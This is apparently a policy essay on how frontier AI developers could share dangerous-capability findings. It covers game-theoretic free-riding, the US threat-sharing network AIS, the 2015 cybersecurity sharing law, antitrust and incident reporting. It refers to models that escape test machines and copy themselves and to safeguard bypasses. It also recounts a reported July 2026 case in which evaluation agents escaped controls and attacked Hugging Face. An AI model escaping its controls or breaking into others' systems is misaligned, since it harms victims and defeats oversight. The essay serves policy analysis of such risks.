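These measures do little to keep the claim itself from leaking. "Alder's next model can break out of a well-defended network and copy itself" is short enough to repeat from memory, and recipients have to know it to act on it. It is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because someone who hears it learns that such a model can be built, though not how. They also learn which company has built one and that it is not yet public.

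Each of those facts is useful. A rival that had given up on a similar test might spend another month and a larger budget on it. A spy would know which company's weights to steal and could start with its contractors, as the Discord group did. A criminal with an open-weight model might try harder to draw out an ability he had assumed it lacked. The SharePoint contest may likewise have shown attackers that a search would succeed, before anyone had published the technique.

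A leaked claim also reaches people unevenly. Attackers who watch for such news may hear it within hours, while a hospital's security staff may hear a garbled version or nothing. Once the claim has leaked, silence mainly harms defenders. Alder should therefore write a short public statement and a page of defensive advice before it warns its first recipient, and have a government response team check the advice. If the claim leaks on day 20 of a 90-day embargo, Alder could publish both that afternoon and still withhold the method.

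## Why members hold back: free-riding and mistrust

A network can protect every secret it receives and still fail because its members share too little. Some members free-ride, taking what others share while contributing little or nothing. Others would contribute but do not trust the recipients. A rule that forces contributions may stop free-riding but drive mistrustful members away.

### Two economic models

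Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed two companies that each hold confidential data and choose how much to spend on protecting it. More spending lowers the chance of a break-in, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a company shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other. Each wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry, so neither company gains when the other suffers a break-in.

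In the simplest version, information from a partner is a perfect replacement for a company's own spending. Suppose each company would spend 10 if it worked alone, and each shares half of what its spending achieves. They settle at the point where neither wants to change its budget, which is

(10 − 0.5 × 10) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.67.

Each company then gets a further 3.33 worth of protection from its partner, so it is exactly as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

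In the general version, sharing never raises spending, but security can improve or worsen. Under one of Gordon and colleagues' formulas, a company that would lose 100 in a break-in spends 9 on security when it is alone and has a 10 percent chance of a break-in. If its partner supplies information worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4 and its risk still falls to 5 percent. Under another formula, sharing leads a company to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its risk rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The company accepts this because it saves more than the extra risk adds to its expected loss.

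Both companies are better off in every version, which is the economic case for ISACs. But each ignores the benefit to its partner when it sets its budget, so together they spend too little. If each company can choose how much to share, Gordon and colleagues found that the only stable outcome is for neither to share anything, even without fear of leaks. This is because a company that shares more gives its partner a reason to spend less, and the partner then has less to share in return.

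Two years later, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two companies selling competing products each decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a company, because news of its break-ins may leak and drive buyers away. But buyers also have more confidence in a company that learns from its competitor, so demand grows and the companies feel less pressure to cut prices. In this model, when one company shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more. The incentive is strongest for large companies and in highly competitive industries.

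The papers disagree about whether sharing replaces security spending or encourages it because they assume different benefits from sharing. For Gordon and colleagues, a partner's information replaces some of the work a company would otherwise do itself. For Gal-Or and Ghose, it also brings in customers, whose business makes further investment worthwhile. Gal-Or and Ghose show that their result depends on how customers respond, since neither company would share if joint sharing put customers off. Both companies would also have less reason to share if shared information made it cheaper for a rival to serve each extra customer, because the rival could then cut its prices. When that saving is large, one company's sharing leads the other to share less, much as in Gordon and colleagues' paper.

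Different parts of a capability finding fit different economic models. A jailbreak report lets the recipient block the technique without having searched for it. An elicitation method might help a rival build a cheaper coding product, the case that worried Gal-Or and Ghose. A bare warning fits neither model well. If Alder, the invented developer of the earlier sections, tells a rival that its model can take over an office network, the rival still does not know whether its own model can do the same, so it has a reason to run more tests. Warnings may therefore encourage spending on evaluations even if customers never hear of them.

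### A game with six members

Both papers concern two companies. A game with invented numbers shows the problem in a network of six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum. In each round, every member has a finding and decides whether to contribute it. A member that contributes loses 3 in staff time, legal review and the advantage it gives away. Each of the other five members gains 1, so their total gain of 5 exceeds the contributor's loss of 3.

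| Other members who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

A member is better off by 3 if it withholds than if it contributes, whatever the others do. If all six withhold for this reason, they all get nothing, although each would have gained 2 if everyone had contributed.

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose the members play round after round and permanently exclude anyone who withholds. A withholder then gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a member that always contributes gains 2 in every round. Let *d* be the value of the next round relative to the present one, so that when *d* is 0.6, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.6 today. The contributor's total is

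2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2 / (1 − *d*).

This is at least 5 when *d* is 0.6 or more. Above that value, contributing pays.

Most companies are patient enough to pass this test. If developers exchanged findings every three months, a *d* of 0.6 would mean they valued a gain a year away at only 13 percent of the same gain today. But *d* also falls when a member doubts there will be a next round. A developer that expects to pull far ahead within months, and to need nothing from the others after that, may have a *d* low enough to make withholding the better choice.

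Exclusion also hurts the members that impose it. With five members left, each gains only 4 − 3 = 1 per round, and contributing is worthwhile only if *d* is at least 0.75. With four left, each gains nothing. A network of six can therefore expel at most one member and still benefit from sharing, and a member that knows this may not take the threat seriously. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so it could expel a bank with almost no loss to the rest.

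A worse difficulty is that the others have to know who withheld. Only Alder's staff know what Alder's tests found. If nobody can ever detect a withheld finding, a withholder gains 5 in every round and a contributor gains 2, so contributing does not pay at any value of *d*. Partial detection is enough in some cases. Let *p* be the chance that the others discover a withheld finding by the end of the round. Contributing then pays if

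*p* ≥ 3(1 − *d*) / (2*d*).

The others need to catch at least one in six withheld findings when *d* is 0.9, at least three in eight when it is 0.8, and all of them when it is 0.6.

Silence doesn't prove that a member is withholding findings, because the member may have found nothing. If each of six honest members had nothing to report in one round out of five, a rule that expelled silent members would have a 74 percent chance of expelling at least one of them in the first round.

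Some withheld findings come to light later. Once Alder releases its model, rivals and government institutes can run their own tests. If the model takes over a simulated network on the first day, they can ask why Alder did not warn them. Alder could reply that it had used weaker tools and got a weaker result. Without dated records of Alder's tests, the others could not easily tell whether this was true.

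### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government runs a network whose participants can receive cyber threat indicators without sharing any. CISA created the network, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016, after Congress passed a law to encourage the exchange of these indicators. Joining is free, and participants' computers send and receive the indicators automatically. Participants include federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. The service costs CISA about $1 million a month.

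These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of DHS, CISA's parent department. The indicator counts include some defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
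| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators left. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS. The inspector general did not name the agency.

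The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one company. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the nearly 5 million indicators in the public collection, which is open to all participants, and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Everyone else together supplied only about 545,000 indicators to the public collection.

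The figure for the early peak may be inexact. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not confirm the 2020 total because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and supplied incomplete and contradictory documents.

### Free-riding and the other explanations

The 2024 figures could be read as large-scale free-riding, with 104 participants relying on one. Some behaviour fits that reading. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the work of seven federal inspectors general, found that the Department of Commerce received indicators through AIS but shared its own only when required.

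But free-riding cannot explain why two-thirds of the participants left, because a free rider has reason to stay in a useful service that is free. Those who left presumably thought the indicators were not worth the work of sorting them, or could get them elsewhere. The Treasury's security operations centre, for example, got the department's indicators through AlienVault, a service that combines threat data from many sources, so the number of readers fell less than the number of direct participants.

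The evidence of low quality is stronger. The eight participants auditors interviewed for the 2022 report generally said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some indicators were false alarms, which can lead a recipient to block harmless traffic. According to IC OIG, the Defense Intelligence Agency could not use information that another agency sent in May 2023 because it was inaccurate, and one Treasury office received warnings from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had become active. The Department of Energy described "information-sharing fatigue" among industry partners who received too many indicators. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of indicators in AIS rose almost tenfold, but the Department of Justice took in a third fewer. This suggests that most of the additional material was of little use to the department, though it may have changed its filters.

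The inspector general also blamed poor outreach. CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. The pause cannot have caused most of the decline, because the number of participants had already halved in 2021. CISA had no plan for keeping participants, which may have contributed to that earlier loss.

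Other participants were unable to contribute. Smaller agencies and companies told auditors they lacked the staff and software to turn their reports into the required format. Some federal bodies thought they had nothing new to offer. These participants look like free riders in the contribution totals, but penalizing them for not sharing would only push them out.

Mistrust accounts for the largest single loss of indicators. The agency that left in 2022 had contributed far more than it could have taken, so it was the opposite of a free rider. DHS OIG's 2022 audit also found that some federal bodies would share with American companies but worried about foreign participants, who could see the same collection. The Department of Justice reported that some companies feared sharing would hurt their competitive position. Others feared regulators and antitrust suits. The law that protects them from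 some of this liability lasts only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The record offers weak evidence of free-riding and better evidence of poor quality and mistrust, but little evidence of any kind about participants' motives. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, none of them a federal agency. Those who replied found AIS useful, but this is expected from participants who had stayed and chose to answer.

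For frontier developers, the most relevant part of the AIS record is its dependence on one contributor. A network for capability findings would handle a few detailed reports rather than millions of short ones, so fatigue should be less of a problem. But if one developer were well ahead, most of the important findings would come from it, and its departure would damage the network as much as the agency's departure damaged AIS.

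### Studies of trust

Few researchers have studied why people trust a sharing network, and their samples are small. *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020) draws on interviews with seven security chiefs and senior managers, each from a different small or medium-sized IT company, about how an online consent process affected their willingness to share. The process offered to anonymize the information and let each company choose what to share, and it increased the participants' trust and intention to share. Seven people are too few to represent even their own industry, and an intention to share is easier to obtain than an actual report. The interviews also left out the employees who would do the sharing.

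Earlier work had not recorded where the difficulties in producing and sharing threat intelligence were concentrated, so *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 analysts, security researchers and engineers about the difficulties they met. They came from five organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams, and they chose from lists of answers or added their own. Such a survey can identify common obstacles, but one limited to five well-staffed organisations would provide little information about the small agencies that dropped out of AIS.

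In a 2002 InformationWeek survey, about 48 percent of respondents said their companies notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said they notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Gordon and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that ISAC members shared very little. The figures are consistent with free-riding, but companies that feared bad publicity would have given the same answer, and many respondents may not have belonged to an ISAC.

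Companies can quickly lose trust in the organization that receives their reports. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing its reports of flaws to outsiders, including possible competitors, and cut its ties. Its complaint, much like the federal agency's concern about AIS, was about where its reports went after it sent them. Gal-Or and Ghose recount this case and another in which someone intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

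The two features in the interview study were anonymity and choice over what to share. Anonymity would help little in a group of six developers, but choice could still help. Alder may readily share a claim if it can decide separately whether to share the transcript and the elicitation method.

### What frontier developers gain and lose

Frontier developers, unlike the members of the six-player game, are not identical. The company with the strongest model tends to discover dangerous capabilities first, so it learns little from its rivals' warnings when they catch up. If the leader gains 0.8 instead of 1 from each rival's contribution, contributing is worthwhile for it only when its *d* is at least 0.75. If it gains 0.6, it only breaks even when everyone contributes, so it would lose nothing by being excluded.

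The leader also gives more away by sharing, because its findings reveal the size of its lead. In early work on unequal companies, Gal-Or and Ghose similarly thought that the company better able to use shared information might have less incentive to share its own. They had not completed that analysis, and it may not apply here, because a company can lead in AI without being good at using others' warnings.

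Leading developers sometimes advertise their findings, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A striking result can attract customers and investors when announced, but a private warning six weeks earlier attracts neither and gives rivals time to respond. Developers therefore have the least incentive to share early warnings, which a network needs most.

Followers can still contribute useful information that depends less on having the strongest model. If a rival reports that it has matched Alder's result, Alder knows to finish warning defenders quickly. A follower may also find a jailbreak that works on Alder's model, or an elicitation method that produces a higher score.

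Several features of the industry favour cooperation. There are few frontier developers, and they deal with one another repeatedly over new models, joint research and government inquiries. Some also need one another commercially. Anthropic, for example, uses its rivals' clouds in Project Glasswing. A company caught hiding a finding could lose goodwill in all these dealings, which would hurt it more than exclusion from a single network.

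Developers also have a stake in preventing each other's disasters, because if one company's model caused serious harm, customers and lawmakers might turn against all of them. Suppose that in the game, warning the others lowers the sender's expected loss from such a disaster by 1. The net loss from contributing then falls from 3 to 2, and contributing becomes worthwhile once *d* reaches 0.4. If the warning lowered the expected loss by more than 3, a member would contribute even in a single round with no threat of exclusion.

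Nobody knows how large this benefit is, and a government may punish only one company. When US officials forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, its rivals may have gained customers. The shared interest is probably stronger for replication than for hacking. A rival's model that copied itself across rented machines could burden every cloud company, including those that develop AI, while the first victims of a hacking model would be the users of vulnerable software. But a shared interest weakens the threat of expulsion, because an expelled company still benefits when the remaining members prevent a disaster.

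### Testing the remedies

The simplest rule would require each member to contribute a minimum number of findings, but members could meet it by sending trivial ones. Counting is also a weak measure of usefulness. The number of indicators shared through AIS rose almost tenfold in a year without any sign that they had become more useful.

A better rule would require each member to run an agreed set of tests on every new model and report the results by a fixed date, including the failures. Any member that stayed silent would then be visibly breaking the rule, and an honest member with nothing alarming to report could say so. Each report would need to state the budget, the tools and the hours spent, or Alder could comply by testing carelessly. The rule would be most demanding for the leading developer, which would have to reveal its progress at every step.

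Members could also give better access to those that contribute more, as Microsoft does in its MAPP programme. A demoted member keeps some benefits, so demotion deters withholding less than exclusion does. In the game, if a withholder dropped permanently to a tier worth 1 per round, contributing would be worthwhile only when *d* was at least 0.75. If the lower tier were worth 2, a member would have no reason to contribute at all.

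Giving members more access when they share more creates a conflict between fairness and safety. A warning that models can now take over office networks should reach every developer, even one that never shares anything, because its ignorance endangers other people. The sharing group can safely restrict only the extras, such as full test tasks and help with elicitation. If most of the value lies in the warnings, tiered access will do little to discourage free-riding.

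A neutral intermediary addresses mistrust between rivals. It could collect members' results by a common deadline and release them all at once, so that no member could read the others' reports before deciding what to send. Urgent warnings could not wait for the deadline. Members would also have to trust the intermediary. AIS already hides its sources' identities, but its largest contributor still left. An intermediary that held only summaries would need less trust, but it would still depend on members to report their findings.

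Outside evaluators can help with that, because they can test a model themselves. In October, CISA, the NSA and other US agencies issued voluntary guidance that recommends independent testing of frontier systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Evaluators may not need to test every model. If they test half of the members' new models and discover half of the withheld findings in those, they catch one withheld finding in four, which is more than the one in six that the game requires when *d* is 0.9.

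Evaluators could easily do worse than this. They may have less time with the model than its developer had, and they may not know the elicitation method that produced the result. They would need contracts that let them tell the other members that a finding exists, and a developer might refuse those terms. An evaluator that depends on one developer for fees and access has a reason to stay quiet. The members could reduce that pressure by paying evaluators from a common fund.

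Detection also makes financial penalties possible. Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member for the others' losses from break-ins, less a fixed subsidy, so that a member would care about its partners' losses as much as its own. The network would need to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affected its risk, which nobody could do for an AI company that had missed a warning. A deposit that members forfeit when caught withholding would be more practical. If evaluators catch one withheld finding in four, a deposit of at least 12 makes the expected penalty at least 3, which is what a member saves by withholding. The network could then punish a member without expelling it, so the member would still receive warnings.

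A deposit would not persuade a leader to join. Suppose the leader gains only 0.4 from each rival's contribution and therefore loses 1 per round by taking part. If the other five members each gave it 0.3, the leader would gain 0.5 per round, and each of the others would keep 1.7 instead of the 1 they would get without the leader. They could give it computing time or cover its share of the evaluators' fees. They would first have to agree in writing on what counts as a finding, because a company compensated for its warnings has a reason to issue too many.

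## Legal protection, reporting duties and public accountability

Fear of lawsuits, antitrust cases and regulators gives companies another reason to withhold findings. Congress tried to remove that fear for ordinary threat data with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies that share two kinds of information: cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

### What the 2015 Act protects

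If Alder, the invented developer, shared a cyber threat indicator with a rival, neither company could be held liable for the exchange, because the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss such cases promptly. Under the Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the exchange would not violate antitrust law either. If Alder sent the indicator to the federal government, officials would have to withhold it from public-records requesters. Another section of the Code would preserve any legal privilege or trade-secret protection the information already had.

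In return, Alder's purpose in sharing must be to protect information systems, and it must remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. Recipients must protect the material from unauthorised access and obey any lawful limits the sender sets on sharing or use.

The duty to obey the sender's limits fills a gap in the Traffic Light Protocol. If a transcript counted as a cyber threat indicator, a line forbidding recipients to train on it would bind them even without a contract. But the provision sets no penalty for breaking those limits, so Alder would still want a contract.

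The Act also limits what officials may do with the information. They may use it for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm, and to prosecute crimes such as fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules. This should reassure a company that fears punishment for volunteering information. It should be less reassuring to a company that fears intelligence agencies will keep a hacking method for their own operations, because the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves authorised intelligence activities unaffected.

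A company that sends indicators to the federal government electronically generally gets the liability protection only if it uses a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. That process passes the indicators on to several other departments, including Defense, so it would be a poor route for a transcript that Alder wanted only two government testers to see. Alder could e-mail the transcript directly to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, but might then lose the protection.

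Sharing remains voluntary, and the Act creates no duty to warn anyone. It also does not let federal agencies withhold indicators from companies that contribute none, so CISA could not have used it to require contributions from the free riders in Automated Indicator Sharing.

### Which parts of a finding qualify

Congress wrote the definitions to cover attacks and software flaws. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, a method of defeating a security control, the harm caused by an incident, or "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised attempt to harm a system or its data. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure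 applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability.

The Act does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out. The table applies the Act's definitions to Alder's findings, but a court could disagree with several of the answers.

| Part of the finding | Covered? | Reason |
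|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Brook's file-transfer program | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| Complete attack transcript | Partly | The attack steps describe how to exploit weaknesses, but details of the model's design do not |
| Threshold claim and scores | Doubtful | They describe what a model can do, not an attack or a flaw |
| Test tasks | Mostly not | They describe a simulated network that nobody needs to protect |
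| Elicitation method | Doubtful | It improves the model's performance, though any attack tools it includes may qualify |
| Safeguard bypass | Arguable | It depends on whether a model's refusal is a security control |
| Route by which a model escaped its test machine | Yes | It is a weakness in software or procedure |
| Rules for detecting a copied model | Yes | They are defensive measures |

A lawyer defending the threshold claim would rely on the catch-all phrase "any other attribute" of a threat. Network defenders can prepare better if they know that attackers may soon have a more capable model. But Alder authorised the attack on its own test network, and nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. The claim describes a possible future tool, which is quite different from an action that threatens a system.

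The safeguard bypass is a closer case. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A model's refusal to write attack code protects other people's systems, so a bypass that unlocks hacking help could qualify. It would be much harder to fit a bypass that unlocks advice on making a pathogen into this definition. The definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, so many ordinary jailbreaks would not count as threats in themselves.

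Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He still wants Congress to add terms for new problems such as distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Felstead takes a similar view of safety research in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and recommends an explicit exemption. Their caution is justified because the present wording protects the most dangerous technical details better than it protects the one-sentence warning that every rival needs.

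### Lapse and short renewals

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed another funding law that retroactively renewed it until the end of September (law firm Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A further stopgap extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

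On 8 December the Act was three days from expiring. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House leaders released a bill that day to fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

Most of the opposition to a longer renewal came from Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee. He wanted an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to lead the committee when Democrats take control in January. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the protections through 2035, as DiMolfetta reported in November.

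The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less if the Act expired, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among companies that already shared. They may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. This is a greater concern for AI developers because their arrangements are new.

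Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires. Alder could safely report Brook's flaw on 10 December, but if Congress did not extend the Act, Alder would have to rely on other law to protect a report made on 12 December.

### Antitrust law outside the Act

Ordinary antitrust law applies to anything the Act does not cover. In 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The agencies would consider why companies were sharing, what they exchanged and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition. Their examples of threat data were technical, such as an attacker's address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

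The agencies relied on their experience with the Electric Power Research Institute, which asked in 2000 whether energy companies could exchange information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department approved, partly because participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. Alder's warning is harder to approve on those grounds because it concerns a product Alder has not released.

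Even the 2015 Act does not permit competitors to exchange "information regarding future competitive planning". Alder's earlier label, "CLEAR from release day", would be safer if it used a fixed calendar date that did not reveal the launch. Alder should also leave out prices, customers and plans for later models.

The 2014 statement used the method in the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible replacements, including guidance on information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still unsure what they could lawfully share through the FMF about rivals copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics.

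A separate dispute over antitrust exemptions has made companies' position more delicate. In September Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded with his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's policy chief said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

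The administration called the companies' exemption request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In September, a senior American enforcer was more open and wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Exchanging a warning is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow down, but a warning can lead to such an agreement. Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer tells its competitors that a model has failed a safety test, and all of them then pause. A court could treat the pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the clearest antitrust violations. If Alder warned three rivals and all four then delayed their releases, an investigator might suspect an agreement even if each company had acted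 alone. Each company should therefore make its own decision about release and keep a dated record of its reasons.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. They were discussing coordinated slowdowns, but a letter is better suited to sharing findings, because the FMF could submit its sharing rules once and get an answer before any member had an urgent warning to send. A letter would not stop private lawsuits, so Congress would still need to amend the Act to give companies full protection.

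Group meetings with officials have lost legal protection too. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished a council in which companies and officials had discussed threats to critical infrastructure. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old council's liability protections (Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*). Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had counted on those protections to speak candidly about their weaknesses. Alder could still brief hospitals through ANCHOR-CI, but its lawyers would probably limit the briefing to general advice.

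### Reporting to governments

Developers can also give findings directly to governments, and some laws now require them to report certain risks and incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table lists the main channels.

| Channel | What the developer provides | When | Recipient | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
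| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Access to models for testing | Before and after release | CAISI | Those the agreement allows |
| White House evaluation framework (voluntary) | Early access to models with strong hacking ability | Up to 30 days | Federal agencies | Officials; the framework is unpublished |
| SB 53: incidents | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Officials; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
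| SB 53: risk assessments | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Officials |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | New York State | State officials; a new oversight office publishes yearly reports |
| EU code of practice: model reports | Test results, risks and safeguards | Normally by release | The EU's AI Office | Officials bound to confidentiality; a public summary where needed |
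| EU code of practice: incidents | Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials bound to confidentiality |

California, New York and the EU also require developers to publish some information. Under SB 53, for example, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain in general terms what they removed.

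SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law would not cover a company that built an equally capable model with less computing power. The EU code is voluntary, but its signatories use it to show they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

None of these rules would have required Alder to report its hacking result immediately. Nobody was attacked, so there was no incident to report. California might learn of the result from Alder's next quarterly summary if Alder concluded that using the model internally could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Office would normally get the test results by release day. By then, the six weeks in which a private warning could have helped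 Alder's rivals would have passed.

Reports to regulators also do not automatically reach other defenders. California officials may pass an incident report to other agencies, but they have no duty to warn Brook or a cloud company. To warn them, Alder would need to use the FMF or contact them directly.

Newer initiatives could narrow the gap. Hersman's proposed threat fusion centre could pass a finding to the government before any incident. A planned industry standards body could define what counts as a serious finding and set common deadlines for sharing such findings. One U.S. Chamber of Commerce contributor thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing antitrust law.

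The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. The Call could help a French agency learn of an American incident, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines.

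### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is a useful test of these channels because it began as an internal evaluation and harmed another company. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August after an investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

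Outsiders therefore had an independent account by August, which is fast for a finding of this kind, but Hugging Face needed information within hours. Judging OpenAI's speed requires knowing when its staff noticed the attack and when they told Hugging Face, so any public account should start with those times.

| Who needed to know | What they needed | Best channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Which systems the agents had reached, and how to shut them out | A direct call, followed by technical details |
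| CISA and law enforcement | Whether the attack was continuing and whether others were at risk | The Homeland Security process for threat indicators, and a call to investigators |
| Other frontier developers | That agents in a hacking test had escaped its controls | The FMF |
| State and EU regulators | The cause, the harm and the repairs | A formal incident report |
| Customers, investors and the public | What happened and whether they were affected | A prompt statement, then an independent report |

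The 2015 Act would have protected OpenAI when it sent Hugging Face the agents' addresses or the weaknesses they had used, but it did not require OpenAI to send anything. Federal incident-reporting law would not have required it to either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain organisations to report attacks that they experience. Congress designed that duty for victims, but OpenAI was the source of the attack and knew things that its victim did not.

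SB 53 fits the case awkwardly as well. Its incident categories mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, not escape, so the exception might not apply. California would still have to show both the deception and the increased risk. SB 53 also lets the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report.

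The EU code comes closer, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear how far that duty extends to a model still in internal testing. A better rule for all three jurisdictions would require a developer to report whenever its model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer should tell the victim immediately and the regulator within three days, and explain the cause later.

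The FMF should have carried a different message. Other developers were probably running similar tests and needed to check their own isolation measures that day, which did not require Hugging Face's private data or a complete record of the attack.

### The case against private channels

The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will share less if sharing triggers reporting duties. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if officials expect a full explanation before investigators have found the cause. It adds that requiring reports does not give an agency the staff to act on them.

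Critics of private channels fear that companies will use them to hide dangers. Alder could tell five competitors that its next model can take over office networks while advertising the model's programming skill to everyone else. The public would have no chance to object before the release. Regulators might learn of the danger only after it caused harm, months after Alder's competitors did.

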